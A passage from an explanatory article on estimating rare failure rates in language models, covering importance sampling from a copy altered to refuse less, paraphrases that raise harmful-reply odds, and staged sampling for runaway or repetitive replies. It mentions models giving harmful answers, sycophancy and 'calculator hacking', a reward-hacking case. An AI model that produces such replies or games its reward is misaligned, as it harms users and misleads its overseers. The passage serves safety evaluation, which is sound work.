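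In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that search methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on which error is worse. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

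### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Weights are much easier to calculate for replies than for prompts, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the prompt fixed and skewed the replies towards harmful ones in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model to make it less likely to refuse, collected the copy's replies and had a judge mark the harmful ones. Each harmful reply's weight was the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counted as a thousandth of a failure.

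The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to measure a probability near one in 10,000. Brute-force sampling also showed that testing each request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each, but to 74% of them at least once when it replied 10,000 times to each.

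The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy, on small sets of leading questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. Both models were much less likely to be sycophantic on the sycophancy questions than to hallucinate on the hallucination questions, and the method saved the most samples on sycophancy, the rarer failure.

Rewording a request could greatly change these probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request.

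They went from single prompts to a whole set by estimating the risk for 30% of the paraphrased requests and using extreme value theory to predict the worst case among the other 70%. This replaced the single-sentence stand-in that Jones and colleagues had mostly relied on. The predictions were good, but the random split would have put different wordings of the same request in both groups, whereas real users may ask for things that aren't in the test set in any wording.

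Outsiders can't use this method on most leading models because it requires access to a model's internals. Later work has looked for more efficient ways to sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the model unsafe in several steps. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and devotes more of the sampling to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

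### A separate estimate for each failure

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's replies, so it also works on closed models. The researchers used it to estimate how often models produce replies of at least 20,000 tokens or get stuck repeating themselves. The prompts are short strings of tokens that a program generates from random numbers and a small model's vocabulary.

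The method estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. To find very long replies, it runs 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. It then generates variations on those prompts, keeps only the ones whose replies are at least as long, and repeats the process. In one case, a third of the prompts in the third group produced replies of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%. The estimate took 2,800 replies in all.

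Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models with prompts from two different vocabularies. They stress that the result depends on both the model and the prompts, and that it isn't an estimate of how often users would see the failure.

| | Very long replies, first vocabulary | Very long replies, second vocabulary | Repetition, first vocabulary | Repetition, second vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
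| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.09% |

Changing the vocabulary cut Qwen's repetition rate by a factor of more than 50. Qwen was much more likely than Nemotron to run on, while Nemotron was more likely to repeat itself. These rankings did not change with the vocabulary, although the models were nearly level on repetition with the first one. Because the ranking depended on the fault, even these two closely related faults needed separate estimates.

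All of these methods predict how often a failure will occur, but someone has to define the failure first, and a judge or a rule has to recognise it. Jones and colleagues fitted a separate line for each substance, and Angell and colleagues altered their models differently for harmful content, sycophancy and hallucination. None of these estimates would have alerted OpenAI to calculator hacking before anyone knew it existed.

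In principle, importance weighting could also estimate average quality. The tester would grade every reply instead of only recording failures, and replace f(x) in the formula with the grade u(x). But a sample designed to find one fault contains few of the requests that determine average quality. If the tester in the court-case example had used 1,980 of the 2,000 tests on requests for court cases and only 20 on everything else, the estimated failure rate for court cases would be very precise, but 99% of the estimate of average quality would depend on those 20 replies.
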